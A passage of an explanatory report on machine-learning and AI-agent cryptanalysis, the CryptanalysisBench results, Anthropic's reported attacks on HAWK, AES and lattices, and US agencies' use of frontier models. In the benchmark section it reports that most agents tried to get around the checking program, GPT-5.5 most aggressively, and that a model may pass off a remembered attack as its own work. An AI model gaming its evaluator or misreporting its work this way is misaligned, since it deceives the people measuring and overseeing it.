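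Neural attacks also do not hold the overall record. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists the best known attacks of any kind, which reach 14 rounds of Speck32/64 and 23 of Simon32/64. Even these are only slightly better than brute force. The one on Speck takes 2^60.58 steps, about 11 times fewer than trying every 64-bit key.

The difficulty of an attack can rise steeply with each added round, so reaching 14 rounds out of 22 does not mean an attack is nearly two thirds of the way to a break. Against AES, which protects much of the world's data and has at least ten rounds, the best attacks take roughly 2^16 steps for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven.

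Progress is also hard to measure because researchers often give their networks different amounts of data. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Neural Differential Distinguisher for Speck32/64 Using Attention Mechanisms and Multi Ciphertext*, extended their own method from seven rounds to eight by showing the network many pairs of encrypted messages at a time, though Gohr had already reached eight with single pairs. Gholizadeh Shahrbejari and Ebrahimi Atani (2026), in *Rich Input Representations in Neural Differential Cryptanalysis*, warn that the result of a comparison may depend on whether the networks get equal numbers of examples or equal numbers of encrypted messages. For example, ten million examples of 32 pairs each contain 32 times as much encrypted text as ten million single pairs.

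Some published claims are probably wrong. Gerault and colleagues found a paper that reported over 90% accuracy against all 28 rounds of GIFT-64 and 100% against the full PRIDE cipher, without the evidence such results would need. Another claimed success against seven rounds of a GIFT variant because the network did well on its training data, though it scored 50.02% on new data. A third reported 53% on a test of 1,000 examples, where chance alone would often shift the score by 1.6 points.

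Larger networks might do better. Those used so far are much smaller than modern language models, and few researchers have tried training on billions of examples. HKHLR's *Exploring Future Directions of Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* describes a German project that uses a computing cluster to supply new examples throughout training. An agency could afford far more computing than a university, and would have little reason to publish its results if it succeeded.

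### Transformers against lattice cryptography

A different group of experiments targets lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions and is used in the main post-quantum standards. One such problem is learning with errors. The secret is a list of n numbers, s, and n is the problem's dimension. An attacker sees many examples of a random list a together with

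b = a · s + e (mod q)

where a · s means multiplying the lists term by term and adding up, e is a small random error, and "mod q" means keeping the remainder after division by q. If s is (1, 0, 1), a is (5, 12, 9), q is 17 and the error is 1, then b is 15. Without the errors, school algebra would recover s from about n examples. With them, each step of the algebra adds errors together until they drown the answer.

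In *SALSA* (2022), Emily Wenger and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict b from a for one fixed secret. Predicting slightly better than chance was enough to start recovering the secret by changing the numbers in a one at a time. If the prediction moved, the matching number in the secret was probably not zero. They could check a candidate secret by seeing whether it left only small errors.

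| Attack | Largest dimension | Type of secret |
|---|---|---|
| SALSA (2022) | 128 | 0s and 1s, with at most four 1s |
| PICANTE (2023) | 350 | 0s and 1s, with up to sixty 1s |
| VERDE (2023) | 512 | mostly 0s, with a few small positive or negative numbers |
| FRESCA (2024) | 1,024 | 0s and 1s, with few 1s |

SALSA, the first result, was a demonstration rather than a threat, because a laptop could find the same secrets by trying all of the roughly 10.7 million lists of 128 zeros and ones that contain exactly four 1s. PICANTE was much more impressive. It recovered secrets that nobody could find by trying every possibility, and it needed only 1,400 intercepted examples where SALSA had needed millions. But it first processed those examples with classical lattice methods, which accounted for a large part of its success.

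Wenger and another group of colleagues compared attacks directly in *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (2024). They used the parameters of Kyber, the basis of the main post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, but with secrets that had very few nonzero numbers. SALSA recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero numbers in 28 to 36 hours, while one standard lattice attack recovered none in more than 1,100 hours. But "Cool and Cruel", an attack that uses the same preparation with ordinary statistics instead of a neural network, did about as well as SALSA. The experiments don't threaten the standard, because a real secret in Kyber's smallest version has about 350 nonzero numbers out of 512. They are a good reason to avoid mostly-zero secrets, which some designers like because they speed up calculations on encrypted data.

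### Reading the device instead of the cipher

Neural networks have had more practical success against the machines that run ciphers than against the ciphers themselves. A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the data it is handling, and a carelessly written program may take longer for some keys than for others. A side-channel attack uses measurements of power, timing or radio emissions over time, known as traces, and can reveal the key even if the cipher has no mathematical weakness.

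In a typical version, the attacker buys a copy of the target device, runs it with known keys and trains a network to predict an internal value from each trace. The attacker then records traces from the target and tests the key one byte at a time. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so the attacker scores 4,096 possibilities instead of 2^128. As with distinguishers, the attacker adds up the evidence from many traces.

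*Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) reviews the results of attacks that use neural networks. Researchers have recovered AES keys from a protected device with a single power trace, where the classical method needed millions. They have trained a network on one device and used it to attack another with over 99.9% accuracy, and in a laboratory they have recovered keys from radio emissions picked up 25 metres away. They have also attacked Kyber's key generation with a single trace.

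Comparing one trace with millions overstates the networks' advantage, because it leaves out the traces used in training. The classical method also usually needs no copy of the device. Still, networks suit this task because power traces, like speech, are noisy signals with real patterns. Some networks can recognise a pattern even when a random delay, added as a defence, has shifted it.

This could help an agency with a seized phone, a smart card or a nearby embassy. It doesn't help with the billions of encrypted messages it has collected from cables, because nobody recorded the power consumption of the phones that sent them.

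### Why a good cipher should be unlearnable

Cryptographers call a cipher secure if no feasible procedure can tell its output from random data noticeably better than guessing. A neural network that is feasible to train counts as such a procedure, so if one can do this, the cipher has a structural weakness.

The connection between cryptography and machine learning is older than modern neural networks. In 1984 Leslie Valiant, a founder of learning theory, used cryptography as evidence that some functions are too hard for any efficient program to learn from examples. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of public-key encryption, discussed the link in *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (1991). A code-breaker trying to work out an unknown key from a cipher's inputs and outputs faces much the same task as a program trying to learn an unknown function, so good cryptography provides problems that machine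 learning cannot solve.

The argument is correct but has limits. Nobody has proved that AES or Speck meets the definition. Cryptographers trust these ciphers because many people have tried and failed to break them, but Gohr's network showed that such people can overlook things. The definition also covers only a cipher's inputs and outputs, so a cipher that meets it can still be attacked through a power trace or a faulty key generator.

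The way networks learn might impose a second limit. Training adjusts a network in small steps, each based on an average over many examples, whereas a classical attack can work on every example individually. Gohr mentioned that naive training struggles with the simple task of deciding whether a 64-bit number contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping any bit reverses the answer, so a network that accounts for only 63 of the bits does no better than guessing, and the average doesn't show which adjustment would improve it. If only a secret selection of the bits counts towards the answer, algebra can identify them from about 64 suitable examples.

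*Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?* (2024), by Avital Shafran and colleagues, proves that learning from averaged training steps does not, at least in principle, make neural attacks inherently weaker. Any attack that works on individual examples has an equivalent that uses only averaged steps and isn't much slower. But the construction starts from a known attack, so it shows only that training can carry out a clever attack. Discovering one from random starting values is much harder.

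A neural network's failure to break a cipher is weak evidence that the cipher is strong, since the cipher may have an algebraic flaw that ordinary training would never find. Language models that reason about a cipher's design can look for such flaws directly.

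## What experiments with language models show about code-breaking

Gohr's neural distinguisher received only encrypted messages and had to find a pattern in them. A language model can start with the cipher's specification and source code, as a human code-breaker does. It looks for a mistake in the design, proposes an attack, then writes and runs a program to carry it out. When the attack fails, the model reads the output and changes the program or the idea. Developers call a model an "agent" when it works through many such steps with software tools.

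Neural networks trained on ciphertext can detect a slight bias that specialists have missed, but they need millions of examples. Agents are good at finding a different kind of flaw, such as a cipher skipping a step when the message is empty. A network trained on ordinary messages would never learn this. Agents can also use the classical attacks that neural networks have struggled to beat, since their training data include papers and textbooks describing them.

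### A test with 191 tasks

In July 2026 Fluri and colleagues released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks for measuring how well AI agents break cryptography. Most of the tasks come from four NIST competitions in which researchers proposed new ciphers, signatures and other schemes and attacked each other's proposals. The benchmark leaves out most of the winning schemes.

Tier 1 has 49 schemes that people have already broken with practical attacks. Tier 2 has 142 schemes for which the team, with a few exceptions, found no published attack fast enough to run. The agents try these at full strength and in three weakened versions. A challenge set has seven well-known ciphers, each cut down to the number of rounds at which the best attack works on paper but is too slow to carry out. For AES, this is seven of the ten rounds.

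The agent works in a sealed environment that contains the scheme's source code. A separate program holds the secret key and grants only the requests that the rules allow, such as encrypting a chosen message. Within two hours, the agent must write a script that breaks the scheme without further help, for example by recovering the key or forging a message. The checking program then runs the script against new keys. If the script only has to tell two cases apart, it must succeed in at least 17 of 20 rounds, which random guessing would achieve about once in 780 tries. This is a cleaner test than most tests of AI research because nobody has to judge whether an argument is convincing.

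The team tested three of Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. Each model had two attempts at each task and passed if either succeeded.

| Model | Tier 1 schemes broken (of 49) | Tier 2, easiest version | Tier 2, hardest weakened version | Tier 2, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 14.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 22.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
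| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 17.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 19.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 35.7% | 16.9% | 8.9% |

All five models solved 24 of the Tier 1 tasks. A common flaw was an authentication tag (a short code that shows nobody has altered a message) that did not depend on the message's length, so two different messages could have the same tag. But roughly 22% of each model's Tier 1 successes relied on bugs in the designers' code, which a programmer could fix without changing the scheme.

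When the models failed in Tier 1, they had usually found the right weakness but run out of time to exploit it. Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, and its score rose from 42 to 47. In Tier 2 it solved 57 tasks it had previously failed, and in about 49 of them the shorter run had already found the weakness. Mythos 5 spent most of the extra time writing and running code. One of the schemes it newly broke was SIKE, which had reached NIST's fourth round before two mathematicians broke it. Mythos 5 needed nearly nine hours to carry out their published attack.

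The five models together broke 14 Tier 2 schemes at full strength, but only two of these, SpoC and KINDI, had a flaw in the design itself. Ten of the other breaks exploited programming bugs, and two exploited gaps in a specification. On other schemes that seemed sound, most of the models spent their remaining time looking for a way around the checking program. GPT-5.5 did this most aggressively, running hundreds of scripted sessions per attempt.

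### Two flaws that people had missed

SpoC is a cipher for small devices that also produces an authentication tag. It loads the key into an internal state and scrambles the state with a public, reversible procedure. SpoC-128, one version of the cipher, skips the initial scrambling when there is nothing to encrypt or authenticate. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 separately found the same two requests, one with an empty message and one with a single block of text, that together expose the whole internal state after only one scrambling. Anyone can then reverse that scrambling to get the earlier state, which contains the key.

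This attack works on the complete cipher. Earlier published attacks worked only on shortened versions, or on a smaller variant when given a great deal of data. People had concentrated on the scrambling procedure, which is the hard part, and overlooked what happens to an empty message.

KINDI is a public-key method for agreeing on a key. Such methods usually guard against tampering by re-encrypting the decrypted result and comparing it with the ciphertext received. KINDI's designers left this check out to save time, relying on an incorrect proof that only one ciphertext could decrypt to any given key. In fact, a slightly altered ciphertext can give the same key, and whether it does depends on the secret. Mythos 5 sent many altered ciphertexts, observed which ones still worked, and recovered the secret from the results.

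As far as Fluri's team could tell, nobody had published either flaw. Neither result needed deep new mathematics. A patient expert could have found both, but experts have little reason to spend weeks on a scheme that NIST has already rejected.

### Recall or discovery

A model may solve a Tier 1 task only because it remembers the published attack. The researchers blocked the agents from looking up attacks and read the logs of successful runs to see whether each attack came from the source code or from memory. The logs are an imperfect guide, because a model told to work from first principles may present an attack it remembers as one it worked out. On a cipher named TRIAD, Mythos 5 wrote that "known attacks exist. But I must work from first principles".

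AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, allowed a better test. Three researchers published an efficient attack on its core in May 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. The attack applies when someone uses one secret with many public starting values. The problem becomes harder as the attacker gets fewer starting values.

The published method recovers the secret from 15 values in about an hour and from 11 in about 33 hours. Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.7 succeeded with 25 values by combining pairs of equations so that the secret partly cancelled out, a trick that was not in the paper. No model succeeded with 15 or 11, and none rediscovered the main idea of the published attack. The results are also erratic, since both models that succeeded with 25 values failed when the number of values was unlimited.

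So the models could work out a fairly good attack on an unfamiliar scheme, but fell well short of what three specialists had done. This result covers only one scheme, and newer models may do better. Among the Claude models, Mythos 5 broke 42 of the Tier 1 schemes, Sonnet 4.5 broke nine, and Haiku 4.5 broke none.

Three of the eight researchers work at Anthropic, whose model ranked first. Automatic checking leaves the researchers little room to inflate the scores, though they used their own judgement to sort successes into design flaws and programming bugs. Repeating the work is a harder problem, because the team got access to Mythos 5 through its Anthropic members. The team could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked this kind of task.

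### HAWK and seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two attacks that the company's researchers developed with Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the model.

One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had reached the third round of a NIST competition for additional post-quantum signatures. HAWK depends on a lattice whose basic shape is easy to recognise only with the secret key. Mathematicians had already proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry, a way of moving the lattice that leaves it looking the same. They did not know whether HAWK's lattice had a usable symmetry of this kind until the model found one.

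The attack roughly halves the effective key size. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected number of steps needed to find the key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, that would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, and short keys were one of its attractions.

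The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for outside customers. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and gave advice mainly on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

The other attack was a meet-in-the-middle attack on AES-128 reduced to seven of its ten rounds. The best attacks of this type build an enormous table of intermediate results and look up values in it. At one stage, the attacker had to try 256 possibilities for an unknown value and look up each one. Mythos Preview devised a "fingerprint" that is the same for all 256, so the attacker needs only one lookup. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but together with some other improvements, it made the attack 200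 to 800 times faster.

Here the model worked almost alone once a researcher had got it to start. It first replied, more than once, that AES was too well studied to yield anything. When it later proposed switching to an easier cipher, the researcher refused and, over the next three days, sent three substantive messages, all in effect telling it to keep looking for something hard and worth publishing. The cost was again about $100,000, not counting the several hundred hours the researchers spent learning enough about the subject to check the result and write it up.

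That difference in checking affects how far outsiders should trust the two attacks. The HAWK attack comes with a program that anyone can run. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, and they later withdrew the scheme from the competition, according to the security company Keyfactor. The withdrawal suggests that they found the attack convincing, since designers rarely give up four years' work (NIST called for entries in 2022) over a doubtful claim. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University (2026) that HAWK had "succeeded in attracting attention" to a new direction and in getting people to test it seriously.

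Nobody can run the AES attack, so confidence in it depends on checking the argument. Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, took nearly a month to check it, and the company also consulted academics. In the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptographer wrote that the two results were "very different in quality".

Neither attack endangers anybody's data. No product relied on HAWK, because NIST was still deciding whether to approve it. The attack on AES works against a version with three fewer rounds than the real cipher, and it assumes that the victim will encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. A machine encrypting a billion billion messages a second would take about 1.3 million years to encrypt that many. Making the rest of the attack 800 times faster does not shorten that time.

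The most impressive result may be a less publicised attack on LEA, a 24-round cipher for low-power devices. The best published attack on 13 rounds needs 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps, which makes it impractical. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages, about a billion, and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is still safe. Anthropic called its results preliminary, but the attack's developers can check it by testing whether it recovers a random key.

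### An attack that wins only on paper

Anthropic stressed in July that the attack on HAWK had no bearing on lattice cryptography in general. On 30 November it published four papers that were relevant to lattice cryptography in general, with results from an unreleased Claude model.

The main paper concerns structured lattices. In the learning-with-errors problem, each example normally has its own random list of numbers, and these lists take a lot of space to store. ML-KEM, the standard based on Kyber, and ML-DSA, a standard for signatures, save space by producing many lists from one, roughly by shifting its numbers along. Cryptographers had long wondered whether an attacker could exploit this regularity. The paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves some structured problems faster than any earlier method once the lattices are large enough.

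The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the method is "dramatically slower" than existing attacks at real key sizes. Anthropic still lost some long-term confidence in structured lattices. Its other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices, which need larger keys and run more slowly.

An attack can be faster for large problems and still be slower at the sizes used in practice. Mathematicians usually rank attacks by how quickly their running time grows as the problem gets bigger. Some algorithms have a running time that grows slowly but is enormous even for small problems, so they are faster only when the problem is large enough for the slow growth to make up for this.

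Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the number of steps in Anthropic's algorithm grows quasi-polynomially with the lattice's dimension n, under certain assumptions about how the scheme's other parameters grow with n. In an invented example, an old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps, while a new one with quasi-polynomial growth takes 2^((log₂ n)³).

| Dimension n | Old attack | New attack | Faster |
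|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2^128 | 2^729 | old |
| 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^1000 | old |
| 4,096 | 2^1024 | 2^1728 | old |
| 16,384 | 2^4096 | 2^2744 | new |
| 65,536 | 2^16384 | 2^4096 | new |

The new attack becomes faster than the old one somewhere above dimension 8,192. At that size both attacks take more than 2^2000 steps, so nobody could carry out either. A designer who uses dimension 512 or 1,024 can ignore the new attack as it stands.

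The danger is that someone could improve the algorithm. Replacing the cube in the formula with a square would reduce the computation needed at dimension 512 from 2^729 to 2^81, well below what the old attack needs. Nothing published suggests that the real algorithm can be improved that much. But mathematicians often improve on the first version of a new method, and the published one is probably not the best possible.

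The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of 21 cryptographers, published an assessment the same day estimating that an attack on even the smallest versions of the standards would take more than 2^1000 quantum operations. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) instead gives 2^1000 as the number of quantum bits the computer would need. Either figure would put the attack far out of reach, since the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms.

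Anthropic noticed no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. The review group expected researchers to improve the quantum attack soon. It still advised everyone to keep moving to the post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. It also recommended using the highest security level a product can support, and combining two methods with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker must break both.

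Anthropic had given its findings to several members of the group two weeks earlier, so they had time to look for mistakes. Their conclusion agrees with Anthropic's, but they had reputations at stake, and some had spent years on lattice cryptography. The company published the main claims in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. This is a useful precaution in this field. On 31 July Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, had circulated a draft that would have been a much more serious threat to lattice cryptography if correct. About two weeks later three other researchers proved that his argument could not work.

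The secrecy before publication also did some harm. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that hints from people who knew about the papers led to several days of speculation that AI had broken the internet's encryption. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, complained that reassuring the public had been left to "random folks like me".

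### The warnings of 2 December

Two days later, NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. That day it also issued the joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director about the AI companies' discoveries.

NSA's warning of a "significant threat" seems at odds with the joint statement's denial of an "immediate and widespread" one. The difference is partly due to the long life of encrypted data and partly to NSA's audience. Its advice covers national security systems, which MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* describes as those used for intelligence, weapons, military command and classified data. Some of that equipment stays in service for decades. If a device checks its software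 with a signature method built into the hardware, its owner may have to replace the whole device when the method fails. NSA's warning also covered quantum computers, which the joint statement's denial left out.

NSA told these operators to inventory their cryptography and buy only equipment that meets its approved list, which includes the lattice standards. CBS News reports that they should isolate and monitor anything they cannot fix immediately. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a deadline connected with the approved list was due on 1 January, so the timing was not entirely a reaction to events.

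*NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, quotes an unnamed US official who said that NSA's warning concerned a discovery other than those in the lattice papers. Many readers had assumed that the warnings were about those papers. The official would not say which companies had made the discovery. Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds* that the connection with Anthropic's papers was unclear, but noted that NSA referred to companies in the plural and left its recommended lattice standards unchanged.

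That second point makes the official's account more plausible. The lattice attack applies to the standards that NSA was telling people to adopt, so it would be an odd reason to hurry. Also, the joint statement was about cryptography "currently in use", most of which is still the older kind.

The investor Nic Carter, quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), speculated about a faster way for ordinary computers to factor large numbers or solve the related problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. Either would affect most websites. NSA's guidance gives only weak clues. NSA told operators to remove several methods that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely, but none were approved for national security systems anyway. Matishak and Martin report that it also temporarily allowed RSA with 3,072-bit keys. NSA would hardly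 have done that if factoring had become easy. A moderate improvement that weakened shorter keys, or a flaw unrelated to factoring, would fit the advice better.

By 3 December the public still did not know which method was affected, how expensive an attack would be, or whether anyone had a working program. The agencies also did not say when they first heard. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Filippo Valsorda, who develops cryptographic software, nevertheless told the Wall Street Journal that the statement was "not business as usual" for the NSA.

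Congress may learn more than the public. Two House Democrats asked for a classified briefing from Anthropic, OpenAI and government officials hours before Anthropic released its papers, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

### What advance notice is worth

In the 1970s GCHQ and NSA knew of important ideas years before academics did, because their own staff had discovered them or because IBM had agreed to keep quiet. In 2026 private companies made the discoveries and gave the US government early notice. Anthropic shared its July results and the lattice papers with the government before publishing them. The government issued its December warnings while the discovery behind them was still unpublished.

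This probably helps an agency that wants to exploit weaknesses in secret, because the agency learns of a flaw before its targets do, without having to find it. Even a few weeks' notice can be valuable if the agency has stored encrypted messages. The agency could also build on the work privately. Anthropic's researchers said they were reaching the limits of their own knowledge and spent most of their time checking results. An agency that employs professional code-breakers would be much better placed to check an attack and improve it.

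NSA could easily afford such projects. The $34 million it had for language technology research in 2012 would pay for 340 like those on HAWK and AES, at $100,000 each. Most would probably find nothing, and Anthropic has published its successes without saying how many attempts failed, but the agency would need only a few to succeed. The government can also negotiate access to the strongest models without the safeguards that keep most academics from doing the same work with the public versions.

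Other governments might also get the discoveries. CBS News notes that a foreign intelligence service could steal an attack stored at an AI company. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told CBS News that these companies need to protect their models like "national security assets".

The argument for the opposite view is that NSA does not control the discoveries. IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years, when few people outside government worked on ciphers. Several companies now have models that can do this work, and their employees and academic reviewers know the results. An agency that exploited a flaw would have to expect someone else to find or publish it. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 reached the same attack on SpoC with the same two requests, which suggests that such discoveries are easy to repeat, though the evidence would be stronger if the two models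 had come from different companies. The open model GLM-5.2 solved 32 of the 49 Tier 1 tasks, and nobody can withdraw it from the people who have downloaded it.

As with software flaws, the likelihood that others will make the same discovery is a reason to disclose it, and the government's public behaviour in December is consistent with this. It warned everyone, and Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to help with the upgrades. If NSA had wanted only to exploit the discovery, it would have had good reason to say nothing. The warning does not rule out exploitation, because the agency can read old messages while others protect new ones.

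Repairing a scheme works best before anyone has adopted it. HAWK's designers could withdraw it without disrupting users, and a standards body could now have agents attack every candidate for less than the price of a small conference. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a lattice cryptographer at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because only failed attempts would increase trust in it.

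Replacing cryptography already in use takes much longer. President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, "Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks", in June 2026 to speed up the government's move to post-quantum methods. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* describes the December statement as building on that order, and NSA (2026) had announced measures under it on 1 October. The most important federal systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys by the end of 2030 and to sign data by the end of 2031. The rest have until 2035. (Matishak and Martin attribute these dates to the order itself, and MeriTalk to a budget office memo that accompanied it.)

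Mythos Preview took 60 hours to find the weakness in HAWK. If a model found an equally serious weakness in the older cryptographic methods that federal systems still use, an agency could read intercepted messages as soon as it had a working attack, and some of those systems might keep producing readable messages for another nine years.

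## What reports and official statements show about US agencies' use of frontier models

An agency that wants to use a company's AI model on intercepted messages has to run it where the company can't read them. By 2026 US agencies were doing this with frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the time. Some of the evidence comes from official orders and court rulings. Much of the rest comes from officials who spoke to newspapers anonymously, some of whom probably had a budget or a policy to defend.

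### From the company to the classified network

ExecutiveGov describes two main ways for NSA to access a model. It can use a service that the company hosts or run the model in an environment that the government controls. A hosted service is quicker to set up, but secret material needs a government environment.

Moving the model there is the easy part, because a trained model is mostly a very large file of parameters, also called weights. A hypothetical model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The company's main worry is theft, since anyone who copies the file has the model.

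Security officials then check the software, the people who will handle it and the building where it will run, and one of them formally accepts the remaining risk. A new version may need new checks, so staff with access to secrets can have older models than the public has.

The model also needs processors with enough combined fast memory to hold its weights, because it uses them again for every word it produces. The two-terabyte model would need at least 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 11 with 190 gigabytes each, and they would have to exchange results constantly.

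The agencies mostly run their classified models on Amazon's cloud, in data centres physically separate from its ordinary ones, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026 republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

On its public service, a developer can log what customers ask, look for misuse and suspend accounts. On an isolated classified network, it can't see the questions or the answers, so it can't tell whether an analyst asked for a summary of a Russian general's calls or an American senator's, or whether the summary was wrong. It also can't correct a fault until the government agrees to install a new version. It has to rely on its contract, on the behaviour it trained into the model, and on any of its staff who have security clearance and work on site.

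A lawsuit later produced some evidence that the isolation is effective. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model, ClaudeGov, after deployment. The government was trying to show that Anthropic was a risk, so it had a strong reason to keep that claim if it could support it.

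### "Any lawful use"

Anthropic says it was the first company to put frontier models on US classified networks, in June 2024. Harris and Cho's policy brief *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that Anthropic and three other American companies signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025.

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights, and fully autonomous weapons, for which it thought current models were too unreliable.

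Both sides had a serious argument. The government interprets surveillance law, often in secret, so its promise to stay within the law gives a company little protection against an interpretation the company would find alarming. But a military that depends on a model can't let the supplier decide during an operation which orders are acceptable.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon, which includes NSA, and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude its products from military contracts. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, under two laws.

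Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, finding that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements. The judge also blocked Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

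The difference was whether the law required a hostile motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic lacked hostile intent, but found that the second law did not require it. The risk that Claude might fail when the military needed it was enough. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later fixed the refusals. The judges also relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

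The court's point about training has merit. A developer loses control of a model once it hands over the weights for use on an isolated network, but any refusals the developer trained into the model work as well there as on a public website.

MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials asked the full appeals court to reconsider. They called the process a sham because Hegseth had announced his decision four days before formally making it. They warned that companies would stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a ban.

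Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms, and by 1 May it had agreements with xAI, Google and six more technology companies for use of their technology on its classified systems. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt quotes the remark from a partial transcript that CNBC reviewed.

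### An exception for NSA

The NSA was apparently using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model, while the Pentagon was telling judges that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. Axios reported this in April, citing two unnamed sources, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 organizations because it was so good at hacking.

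The New York Times reported in May that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and that the agencies' classified data centres had too few of them. Anthropic's Mythos ran more efficiently on those chips but could also use the previous generation. Officials said that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had therefore authorized NSA to keep using Mythos despite the designation. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also did not cover NSA.

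The shortage was partly due to a lack of suitable data centres. Grace Blackwell chips need a lot of electricity and special liquid cooling, and the agencies had not budgeted enough in earlier years for data centres that could provide both. Cloud companies can't quickly convert an ordinary data centre to classified work. The White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to address the shortage, subject to congressional approval, and was moving $800 million from other purposes to get some computing capacity sooner. Even if Congress had funded the request immediately, the agencies would have faced a significant delay.

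The request was about 265 times what NSA spent on language technology research in 2012, though it covered hardware for several agencies. The officials who described the shortage may have exaggerated it to help get the request through Congress. Steven Cheung, a White House spokesman, attacked the "selectively sourced, unverified claims" in the press but did not specifically deny a shortage.

In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at NSA to adapt Mythos and support its use. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the newspaper also claimed that NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that the model could help break into networks in China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in any active operation.

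### The June cut-off and the unsigned contract

Anthropic released a stronger model, Mythos 5, to a small group of users on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Mythos 5 and a related public model, Fable 5. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer in response.

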